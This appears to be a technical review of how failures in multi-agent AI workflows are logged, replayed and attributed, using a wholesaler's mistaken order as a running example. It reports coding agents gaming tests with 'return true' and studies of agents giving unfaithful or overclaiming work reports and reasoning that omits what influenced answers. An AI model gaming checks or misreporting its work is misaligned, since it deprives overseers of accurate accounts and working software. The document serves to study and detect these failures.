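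In 660 customer-service runs, no detector reached a score of 0.70 at any point, even with the complete trace. In 376 runs by programming agents, one detector scored 0.74 after only a quarter of the run, but it had probably learned little beyond run length. Failed runs in that collection tended to be shorter than successful ones, and a formula that used only length scored 0.79. Researchers can also locate the quarter mark only after a run ends, because nobody knows during the run how long it will be.

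Zhao and colleagues also tested checks that look, before a run starts, for permissions the agent does not need. The best method, a checker model, did only modestly better than flagging every permission.

For most workflows, catching a failure late is good enough if it happens before the first irreversible action. In the wholesaler's case, that means checking just before the order goes out, when the whole trace and the €24,000 total are available. Workflows that take irreversible actions throughout a run need a check before each one.

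### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, whose products control access to company systems, set up a three-person software factory team in July 2025 and barred people from writing or reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the AI agents made little progress until the team added tests, and that the agents then began taking shortcuts. One was to write code consisting of "return true", which reports success whatever the input and so can pass a narrow test without doing anything useful.

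The StrongDM team concluded that an agent could too easily satisfy or rewrite any test stored alongside the code. It replaced tests with scenarios, which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish and are often stored where the coding agents cannot see them. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep revising the software until it passes the hidden scenarios and continues to pass them.

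StrongDM's software has to work with services such as Slack and Google Drive, but thousands of trial runs an hour would soon exceed those services' usage limits. The team therefore had agents build imitations of six such services. According to Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, the agents worked from each service's public documentation, and the team aimed for full compatibility with the software that customers' programs normally use to connect to the real service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each imitation with the live service until it finds no more differences in behaviour.

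The team measures success by what it calls satisfaction, the percentage of all simulated attempts that would probably have satisfied the user. A checker model helps to judge this. The measure suits products whose behaviour varies from run to run, but it treats all failures alike. A score of 97% over 1,000 attempts could mean 30 minor annoyances or 30 times that a stranger got into a customer's files. McCarthy does not say how many defects have reached customers, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system works.

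The approach is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison, who visited in October 2025 and was impressed, finds the approach far less interesting at that price. Checking also takes time. *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (Osmani, 2026) describes a small factory Osmani built, in which one feature took 7 minutes because the checks passed at once. Another took 56 minutes, with two rejections and a decision by a person.

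Stanford Law School objects that when AI judges the work of AI, the builder and the inspector may have the same blind spots, and that more tests cannot fully remove this risk. Human testers are useful partly because they make different assumptions from the programmer. This problem of shared misses matters more for security software, where a product can do everything a customer asks and still be unsafe. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent systems and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which a run passed its tests despite a security problem. Those were conventional tests, so the result supports StrongDM's decision to abandon such tests as much as it supports the objection.

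The team's closest thing to a reply is navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), written by one of its members, though it does not mention Stanford. It recommends keeping the checks out of the coding agent's reach and requiring proof from before and after each change. For a bug, the agent must show the failure happening before the fix and no longer happening after it. If the agent cannot reproduce the bug, it must be allowed to stop without changing anything, because otherwise it may invent a bug to fix. The post concedes that a checker can still test for the wrong thing, and that an imitation of a real service can gradually stop matching it.

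These precautions guard well against cheating but less well against honest mistakes, since an agent that misreads a service's documentation could build the same misunderstanding into both the product and the imitation. Comparing the imitation with the live service would expose the mistake. This comparison is probably the most valuable part of StrongDM's system, but only if the team keeps repeating it. The wholesaler's trouble began when the supplier changed its price list, and an imitation built the week before would have passed every test without reflecting that change.

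HumanLayer, which makes tools for AI programming, reported a worse experience. Osmani relates that it ran a fully automated factory for about four months with nobody reading the code, then hit a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to pinpoint. Osmani would leave a process unattended only if the check on it is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake, and would keep people reading any code that controls logins or billing. By that standard, StrongDM's product is among the least suitable to build this way.

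## What records does a diagnosis need?

Engineers diagnosing a failure can work only from what the workflow recorded. To find out why its workflow ordered 600 boxes instead of 50, the wholesaler needs to know what each step received and produced, but its purchase orders contain only the final result.

### What a trace should hold

According to Huo and colleagues, each step in an agent's trace contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and the result. A business workflow needs more records because it has several agents and people keep changing the software. The table lists the main items and, for each, a question about the wholesaler's order that engineers could not answer without it.

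| Recorded for each step | Question that needs it |
|---|---|
| Input | Did the ordering agent receive the wrong pack size or produce it? |
| Output | Which step first wrote down a pack size of 1? |
| Acting agent | Did the ordering agent place the order, or did another program on the same account? |
| Time | Did the reading step run before or after the supplier changed its list? |
| Model version | Was this the model that had read the old list correctly? |
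| Instructions in force | What had someone told the reading step to look for? |
| Tool response | What was in the price list when the step read it? |
| Permission used | Which credential allowed a €24,000 order? |
| Delegating agent | Which agent or person asked for the order? |

A trace can also look complete and be wrong, which an investigator would probably find harder to notice than a missing file. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two made-up financial tasks and describes several defects in the logs. When the software could not find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default. The log does not distinguish defaults from real decisions, so an investigator could easily mistake a default for the agent's decision. For some requests, the log shows a temperature of zero (temperature controls how randomly a model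 chooses its words), although the software had sent no temperature. The software also rewrote some logs with empty lists in place of the tools' responses.

### OpenTelemetry's format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programmers a common way to record what their software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start and end times. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows that the spans from an agent's run form a tree. The top span covers the whole run, and each span beneath it covers one call to the model or one use of a tool.

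OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the model requested, the temperature and the random seed. It also defines a span for a workflow that coordinates several agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes fields for a tool's name, an identifier for the tool call and the type of any error.

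By default, these spans leave out the model's instructions, the messages it receives and sends, and each tool's inputs and outputs. A company has to opt in to record this content, which OpenTelemetry says is often sensitive and large. For live systems with sensitive or high-volume data, the project recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

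This default helps engineers find out why an agent is slow or expensive. It is much less useful when the result is wrong. A default trace of the wholesaler's run would show which steps ran, their order and duration, and that none raised an error, but it would not contain the pack size.

The format is also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August. Another gap, the AI company TinyFish points out, is that the agent fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act. The tree of spans can show which agent called which, but not whether the calling agent had any authority to pass on.

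### The field that settles the wholesaler's case

For the wholesaler, the most useful record is the tool response in the reading step, which is the supplier's price list as the step received it. Suppose the old list gave "Pack size: 12", and the new one gives "Order unit: 1 box" and "Contents: 12". An engineer with a saved copy of the new list could see within minutes that the list was correct and that the reading step had taken the wrong number. If the saved copy gave "Contents: 1", the mistake would be the supplier's.

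No other field can show which of these two explanations is right, because every later step uses a pack size of 1, which fits both. Downloading the list again a week later is unreliable, because the supplier may have changed it. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the saved list would be in an opt-in field, so the wholesaler would have it only if someone had switched that field on before the failure.

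### Why a rerun may not reproduce the failure

The saved list shows which step went wrong but not why. To find out why, engineers usually try to reproduce the failure through replay, which means running all or part of a workflow again from a saved state.

Rerunning the workflow with the same input often doesn't reproduce the failure, partly because of chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random. Suppose the reading step misreads the new list one time in ten. Three reruns would all be correct with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and eight would all be correct 43% of the time. An engineer who tried three times might well conclude that the fault was somewhere else.

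At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable piece of text, but a hosted model's output can still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes requests from different customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the chip groups its calculations. Because computers round numbers as they add them, a different grouping can produce a slightly different total. If two pieces of text are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may differ.

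Engineers can remove this variation by giving up some throughput. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model, but lost about 61.5% of the server's throughput. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a model on a local machine produces exactly the same output each time if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. A business that rents access to a model normally can't control how many requests the model handles at once or fix the seed.

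Even when a rerun gives the same result, the agent may have reached it differently. In one of Khatchadourian's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 data problems three times. It made the same decision all three times for 84% of them, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. For one problem, it decided to quarantine a faulty record in all three runs, but called the tool that refers a problem to a person only in the first.

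The outside world changes too. If the supplier noticed the confusion and reworded its list on the seventh day, a later rerun would order 50 boxes and the fault would seem to be fixed. The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model.

### Replaying from saved responses

Engineers can avoid most of these problems by saving every response during the original run and playing the responses back. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that saves the input and output whenever an agent calls a model, uses a tool or chooses what to do next. In a full replay, each of these steps returns its saved output, so the run repeats exactly without calling a model. An engineer can also run selected parts live with new code while everything else stays fixed.

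One of Chawla and Koul's six test cases is a confusion of units much like the wholesaler's. A trading agent treated a request for about $1,000 of shares as a request for 1,000 shares, and sold about $190,000 worth. They replayed the agent's saved instruction to a corrected trading tool and confirmed that the new check blocked the sale. Full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row, and recording added only 23 microseconds per call. But they built the six cases themselves, with three steps each and simulated models, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how well it would handle a long, messy failure.

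*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes what an exact replay requires. The task, code and configuration must be the same, and the record must include every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. Even one unrecorded clock reading or database query can break the replay. The ordinary software that runs between these events must behave the same way when given the same inputs. The replay system must also check that each saved result belongs to the current request before returning it.

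Replay must also avoid repeating the original harm. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of the agent's files before and after each step, so it can restore them to any point without rerunning earlier commands. The wholesaler would need similar protection, since a replay without it could buy another 600 boxes.

To measure how often the reading step makes this mistake, an engineer has to give the saved price list to the live model many times and count the errors. An exact replay cannot be used for this, because it only returns the saved misreading. The test is possible only if the same version of the model is still available.

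### The agent's own account

Three studies from 2026 compared programming agents' reports with the records of what the agents had done. All three give reasons for caution about relying on an agent's closing summary, or its answer when asked what happened, instead of the trace.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real sessions and found that an agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, but these reports were no fuller in sessions where a person later had to correct the work. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. The reports would therefore be most likely to mislead an investigator about the runs that strayed from their plans.

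Some reports are false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 37% of 435 sampled reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In one conversation, an agent told a user that its change would ensure that some missing database tables existed. Its code discarded every instruction for creating them, and the agent discovered this only after the user hit the same errors and complained.

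In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had done it. Agents failed in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though the test was lenient and required them only to have seen one distinctive line from every file. In 80.4% of those failures, they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap, although nobody had pressed them to hide anything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

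Software can check such reports if it has the trace. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the records, and it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. But a model used as a checker can accept too many claims. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, a model marked 66 of 99 sampled claims as supported, while a human reader accepted only 36. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

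The reasoning that many models write out before they answer can also leave out what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer and answers hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. In their main results, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was also longer, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily honest.

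Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so some models' reasoning is much better evidence than others'. The scoring method also matters, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The reasoning is still worth saving because it often contains things the answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. These counts rely on keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting to following it. A deployer also may not receive the full reasoning. Of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 11.5% included any reasoning, and it was typically about 40 characters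 long, which suggests it was a summary.

The wholesaler would learn little even from an honest ordering agent. The agent would correctly explain that it ordered 600 boxes because it needed 600 items and used a pack size of 1.

### Records split between companies

If a vendor runs the ordering software, the wholesaler may have only the purchase orders. The vendor has the trace, and the model developer has only unconnected requests. Each company could search its own records and find no error. Wang notes that even a gateway, a program through which a company routes its model calls, doesn't record planning or tool use that happens elsewhere.

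The companies can join their records if the records share an identifier. A web standard called Trace Context lets each program send a trace number with its request to the next program. This works only if every company passes the number on and stores it. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to match their records by stolen credentials and the name of a server.

Each agent also needs its own identifier. If all the wholesaler's programs log in to the supplier's website through one account, the supplier's records show only that the wholesaler placed an order. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a proposal by Chan and colleagues to keep identifiers and activity logs outside the agent, because an agent's description of itself may be unreliable.

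An identifier shows who acted but not on whose authority. Investigators also need a delegation chain, which records who authorised whom and within what limits. The wholesaler's chain might run from the purchasing manager to the workflow and then to the ordering agent. OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, has had an extension since 2020 that lets an access token identify both the party acting and the party it acts for. If the manager could spend only €5,000 but the agent's credential had no limit, a full chain would show which step failed to pass on the limit.

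### Protecting and storing the trace

The company that holds a trace may have a reason to alter it. One safeguard is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a record. If anyone alters the record, the code changes. In a hash chain, the software calculates each code from the new record and the previous code, so altering one record changes every code after it. The holder could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly give the latest code to someone else. For example, a vendor could send it to the wholesaler every night.

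This shows that nobody has altered the trace since then, but not that the trace was accurate or complete to begin with. Khatchadourian adds that a hash can reveal a change but not the original value, so the company has to keep the content as well. People can also destroy evidence accidentally. OpenAI's responders wiped the agents' message board when they rebuilt the file service in July, and should ideally have copied it first.

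Storing text is fairly cheap. Huo and colleagues note that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), which is about 400 kilobytes. A company with 10,000 such runs a week would accumulate roughly 100 gigabytes in six months, which costs a few dollars a month to keep in basic cloud storage. If the software saves the whole conversation again at each of 40 model calls, the total is about 20 times larger, though still affordable for most businesses. Services that make logs searchable charge considerably more.

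Privacy is a harder problem because a trace copies whatever the agent handled, which may include passwords, medical details or customers' messages. Chawla and Koul's tool removes sensitive values before it saves anything, but an investigator may later need one of those values. Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code is a reasonable compromise in many cases, because it still shows whether two steps concerned the same person. Privacy is easier to protect in the wholesaler's case, since a price list contains little or no personal data. Some companies may also prefer to keep fewer records because a court could order them to disclose what they have.

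### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

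Keeping logs for six months would have covered the oldest of the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted, which the company found four to five months later. It is less clear what the logs must contain. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, so another high-risk system might comply without saving its tool responses.

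None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer in a package of changes known as the omnibus. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the wholesaler's workflow would probably be exempt. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan among its examples of high-risk uses, and ordering stock resembles none of the examples. Whether anyone still has the price list from the first night will depend on the software's settings and on what the wholesaler's contract requires the vendor to keep.

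## How is the step that caused a failure found?

Even if the wholesaler has kept a complete trace, including the price list as the reading step received it, someone still has to work out which step caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution. With five steps, an engineer can do it in minutes. Traces from larger systems can have more than a hundred steps, and Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *ASCon* that developers often spend several minutes to tens of minutes on each one. Researchers are therefore trying to automate the work, usually by giving the trace to another language model.

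### What counts as the cause?

An attribution method takes the trace of a failed run and identifies one agent and one step as the cause. Researchers usually score it against experts' labels of the same traces. Agent accuracy is the share of traces for which the method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it identifies the exact step. Step accuracy is harder to achieve because one agent often acts many times in a run, so a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

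The experts need a definition of the cause before they can label anything. Most studies look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express this as a formula. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, and let R(i) be the run that would follow from correcting step i. Then:

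decisive error = min { i : Z(R(i)) = 0 }

In the wholesaler's run, the forecast of 600 items was right, so step 1 needs no correction. If the reading step had recorded a pack size of 12, the ordering agent would have ordered 50 boxes and the checker would have approved them. The decisive error is therefore the misread pack size in step 2.

A correction has to replace something wrong with something right, or the formula can identify a correct step as the cause of the failure. For example, changing the forecast from 600 to 50 would also have produced an order for 50 boxes, because the agent would have divided 50 by 1. A program that altered steps at random until the order came out right might therefore identify the forecast as the cause, even though the forecast was correct.

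Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, which could be called the point of no return. Let P(t) be the first t steps as they happened, and let c be any way the run could continue from there. Then:

point of no return = min { t : Z(P(t) + c) = 1 for every possible c }

After the misreading, the wholesaler's run could still have ended well. The ordering agent might have flagged an order 12 times the usual size, or the checker might have rejected it. Failure became unavoidable only at step 5, when the workflow sent an order that nobody could cancel. Step 5 is therefore the point of no return, even though it only carried out an instruction.

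Chen and colleagues add a rule that assigns the failure to a later step if that step was supposed to catch the error and missed it. For the wholesaler, this rule could give yet another answer, the checker in step 4. But the checker's job was to compare the order with the recorded pack size, and it did so correctly. Whether it missed anything depends on what its designers meant it to check.

Correcting the checker, for example by making it consult the supplier's list, would also have prevented the failure. Step 2 counts as the decisive error instead of step 4 only because the definition selects the earliest candidate. This convention is sensible for programmers, since an early fix often removes the later errors too. It is less obviously right for deciding who should answer for the loss. A company might reasonably expect a language model to misread a list now and then, and hold the people who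 built the checker responsible for giving it no way to detect the mistake. Which error is called the cause of the €22,000 loss is therefore partly a choice. Neither formula can identify the missing spending limit as a cause, because it is not a step in the trace.

### Reading the trace

The simplest methods prompt a language model to find the step that caused the failure. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole trace and identifies the responsible agent and step. In the step-by-step method, it receives the trace one step at a time, judges after each one whether the failure started there, and stops when it judges that it did. In binary search, the model picks the half of the trace that contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

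Binary search needs seven questions for a trace of 128 steps, but a single wrong answer leads it to the wrong step. If the model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, it gets all seven right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgentRx that checks the trace against constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should meet. It passes any confirmed violations to a model as extra evidence for the final choice. For the wholesaler, a useful constraint would be that the recorded pack size must match the supplier's list. The failed run would still satisfy a constraint that the order must match the recorded pack size.

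Deng and colleagues' own system, DeFA, builds a graph of how information moved through the run. In the wholesaler example, arrows would lead from the forecast and the recorded pack size to the order, and from the order to the checker's approval. DeFA identifies suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and how later steps used it, and then estimates which correction would have prevented the failure.

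In one of their examples, which resembles the misread price list, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. Another left out the film *Demon Slayer* when it compared the rankings at step 16, so the count at step 19 was five instead of six. The graph linked these three steps. Because the table contained the film but the comparison omitted it, DeFA placed the error at step 16, as the human experts had.

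Liao and colleagues' system also builds a graph. It works backwards from the wrong result to find the steps that contributed to it, then forwards to mark where an error appeared, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. Removing this search lowered its step accuracy on a set of short traces from 50% to 33%. The system shortlists up to four steps and uses a model to predict whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. It does not carry out the corrected run, so a plausible but wrong guess can pass this test.

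Some researchers train a model specifically for attribution. *AgenTracer* presents one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards. Its developers produced labelled examples by replaying runs with changes and by planting faults in them. On the benchmark Who&When, the model beat much larger models of 2025 by up to 18.18%. Trained models have since improved quickly, at least on familiar data. Jiang and colleagues tested several on AgenTracer's own collection of traces, and found that AgenTracer identified the right step in 22.4% of cases and their newer model, ASCon, in 63.3%.

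### Replaying the run with one step changed

Replaying a run can test a suspected cause without relying on a model's opinion. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes two such methods. DoVer changes an intermediate state of the run and checks whether the failure goes away. FAMAS compares successful and failed runs, and ranks agents by how suspicious their pattern of appearances is.

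Chen and colleagues used a limited version of replay. A model first proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. The software then replayed the run as far as a suspect step, changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps. The replay stopped there because many runs failed later for other reasons, even after a good correction. The method raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The test can show that a correction improves the agent's next three steps, but not that it would have saved the whole run.

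A replay also needs a baseline. If the reading step misreads the new price list only occasionally, rerunning the workflow from step 2 would usually produce the right order even without a correction, so one good result after a correction would prove little. It is better to rerun the later steps with the saved misreading to confirm that they still order 600 boxes, then change only the pack size to 12 and run them again.

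Some methods for finding the step that caused a failure need many reruns from the same point. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents cannot undo sending an email or deleting a file, so these methods cannot be used for many real tasks.

### How accurate are the methods?

Most of these methods have been tested on Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed traces in which agents were answering questions that required several steps of research, often on the web. The 126 short traces average about 9 steps, and the 58 longer ones have up to 130. When the benchmark appeared, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Liao and colleagues put the step accuracy of random guessing at 19.1% for the short traces and 4.2% for the long ones, which is about 14% overall. The best step accuracy was therefore close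 to chance at first, but methods published later in 2025 did much better.

Deng and colleagues tested eight methods on all 184 traces, using the same models for each. The table shows some of their results with GLM-5.2, the model with which DeFA scored best. ErrorProbe, which came closest to DeFA at finding the exact step, works backwards from the visible symptoms and has specialised agents test theories about the error.

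| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 67.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA's advantage depends on information about how steps affected each other. When the researchers removed this information from the final stage but kept the same list of suspected steps, step accuracy fell to 40.2%.

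The last column makes the methods look more useful than they are. In a nine-step trace, always naming the middle step would give an answer within three steps of the correct one for seven of the nine possible positions.

In their own comparison, Liao and colleagues' method had the highest step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, with 50.0% on the short traces and 32.8% on the long ones. This works out at about 44.6% overall, lower than DeFA's score. They used GPT-4o, a much older model than GLM-5.2, so the lower score doesn't show that their method is worse.

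Better general models, prompted directly, may achieve much of what the elaborate methods achieve. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several commercial models this way. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short traces and 35.7% of the long ones, and Claude Opus 5 did about equally well. These scores appear to come from only 63 short and 28 long traces, so one more correct answer on a long trace would raise the long-trace score by 3.6 percentage points.

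### Long traces and missing inputs

Accuracy falls steeply as traces get longer. DeFA found the right step 45.8% of the time on Who&When traces of 11 to 32 steps, and 17.2% of the time on traces of 33 to 130 steps. The result on the longer traces was still better than any competitor's and far better than chance.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 long failed traces in which the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods found this error in 13.2% of traces. The paper's own method found it in 24.1% and identified the right role, such as planner or programmer, in 51.1%.

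Early errors are probably harder to find because their effects take time to appear. In one of the systems Chen and colleagues studied, the methods located 52% of the errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. The wholesaler's misreading happened in the second of five steps, and the next agent used it. In a longer workflow, dozens of correct calculations might come between a wrong number and its first visible effect.

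An incomplete record makes the step that caused a failure even harder to find. Who&When includes what each agent produced but omits much of what it received, such as its instructions and the exact messages it could see. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of its cases. They built another collection, TraceElephant, by running three agent systems 380 times and keeping the 220 failures, with every input and output. Each failure comes with a working copy of the system for replay.

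With complete traces, the paper's best method that did not use replay identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the system description, the same method scored 54% and 17%. Removing the inputs alone lowered step accuracy to 19%, so the inputs account for most of the difference. The paper describes the gain from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but even with complete traces the method got the step wrong 70% of the time.

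Knowing the correct result of the task also helps. The same method's step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the researchers withheld it. The wholesaler knows that it should have ordered 50 boxes, but a customer who received bad advice from an agent might not know what the right advice would have been.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Some published scores are far higher. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of 300 traces from *Who&When Pro*, a newer collection of 12,326 failures. The all-at-once method scored 69.7%, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark.

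Each failure in this collection was made by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and planting an error there, so the error's location is known without having to ask experts. The text traces are also short, averaging about six steps, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from.

Planting an error can also leave clues that a natural failure would not contain. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of 311 traces, the agent's written reasoning always stopped after the planted error. Picking the last step with reasoning identified the planted error 99.7% of the time, without requiring any understanding of what had gone wrong.

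In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a large difference in accuracy between planted errors and natural failures. Their program learns which words and word fragments distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same trace. It identified the faulty step in 90.86% of the 6,257 text traces with planted errors, and in 86.75% when they masked the words that carried most of the content. On 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, it identified the step in 27.06%, compared with 23.85% for a general language model with no training for the task.

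Duan and colleagues also tested the program on traces with planted errors from agent systems that they had kept out of its training. It found the right step in 49.03% of the traces, slightly below the 49.38% that always naming the last step would have scored. A buyer who sees an advertised accuracy of 90% should therefore ask whether the errors were planted and whether the test included systems that the method had never seen.

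### Does the model contain an answer that it doesn't give?

Zheng and colleagues asked whether language models lack the information to find the faulty step or have it but fail to use it. They studied seven small models whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. As each model read a trace, they recorded its activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the end of each step. They then trained a probe, a simple formula, to pick out the faulty step from those numbers.

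For all seven models, a probe on the model's activations found the right step more often than the best of three prompting methods, on both short and long traces. For Qwen 7B, the largest of the seven, the best prompting method found it in 14.3% of the short traces and the probe in 47.6%, which is close to the commercial models' scores. On the long traces, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

The researchers also tried to make the models use this information. They identified parts of each model that tended to focus on the faulty step and fed their output into other parts that strongly influenced the answer. This technique, which they call grafting, raised Qwen 7B's score to 30.2% on the short traces but only to 10.7% on the long ones.

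They conclude that the models encode much more about the failure than they express. This may be right, but the probe learned from labelled traces in the same benchmark, so it may instead have picked up regularities in the data, such as where errors tend to occur or which agents tend to make them. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that similar internal numbers separated the faulty step from the others only to a limited extent until further training improved the separation.

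For now, the finding is more useful to model developers than to deployers. A wholesaler that rents access to a commercial model can read the model's answers but not its activations.

### What kinds of error cause failures?

In TraceElephant, roughly half or more of the failures began with agents that dealt directly with the outside world, for example by browsing websites or editing code. Planners and coordinators accounted for another 18% to 29%, depending on the system. The wholesaler's reading step belongs in the larger group because it interpreted a document that another company could change.

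The best-known classification of these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 types of failure and draws on more than 1,600 traces. It covers faults in system design, in coordination between agents and in the checking of results. Huo and colleagues' review concludes from MAST that poor coordination and design can do as much harm as the model's own errors.

This is a problem for methods that must name a step. In the wholesaler's run, the reading model misread the list, and a design flaw gave the checker the same wrong record. An attribution method would probably report the misreading and leave out the design flaw. If the company then replaced only the reading model, the checker would still be unable to catch the next wrong pack size.

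Identifying the type of error also seems harder than finding its location. On the planted errors, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time but chose the right type in only 41% of cases.

### Do experts agree about the cause?

For natural failures, a method's score can be no more reliable than the experts' labels. Three people with experience of building and debugging such systems labelled the failures in TraceElephant. Agreement between their first, independent judgments was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, but another group of experts might have settled some of the disagreements differently.

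*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer is misleading. It attributes much of the apparent weakness of language models to this design. The objection has force, because a method that blamed the wholesaler's checker would score zero against a label of step 2, even though many engineers would think it better to fix the checker. But disagreement between experts cannot explain all of the errors, since scores on long traces are very low and rise sharply when researchers add the missing inputs.

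Sometimes no single step is decisive. Suppose the forecasting step had also failed and forecast 7,200 items instead of 600. With a pack size of 1, the agent would have ordered 7,200 boxes. Correcting only the pack size would still leave an order for 600 boxes (7,200 ÷ 12), and so would correcting only the forecast (600 ÷ 1). Neither correction alone would make the run succeed, so the formula for the decisive error identifies no step, but a method that must always return one step would still return one.

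People agree more readily on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* had people classify failures in a software engineering benchmark, where the fault might lie with the agent or with a badly designed task. Their agreement was 0.929 on a similar scale, and the best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker judges consistently blamed the task too often and produced plausible defences of the agent. In a commercial dispute, such a judge would tend to favour the vendor by excusing the software and blaming whoever wrote its instructions.

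Another weakness is that the failures in Who&When are old, coming from agent systems published in 2024. Who&When Pro's developers expect failures to become subtler as agents improve, so today's methods may do worse on today's failures than on old ones. The published answers may also have been in newer models' training data, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding causes.

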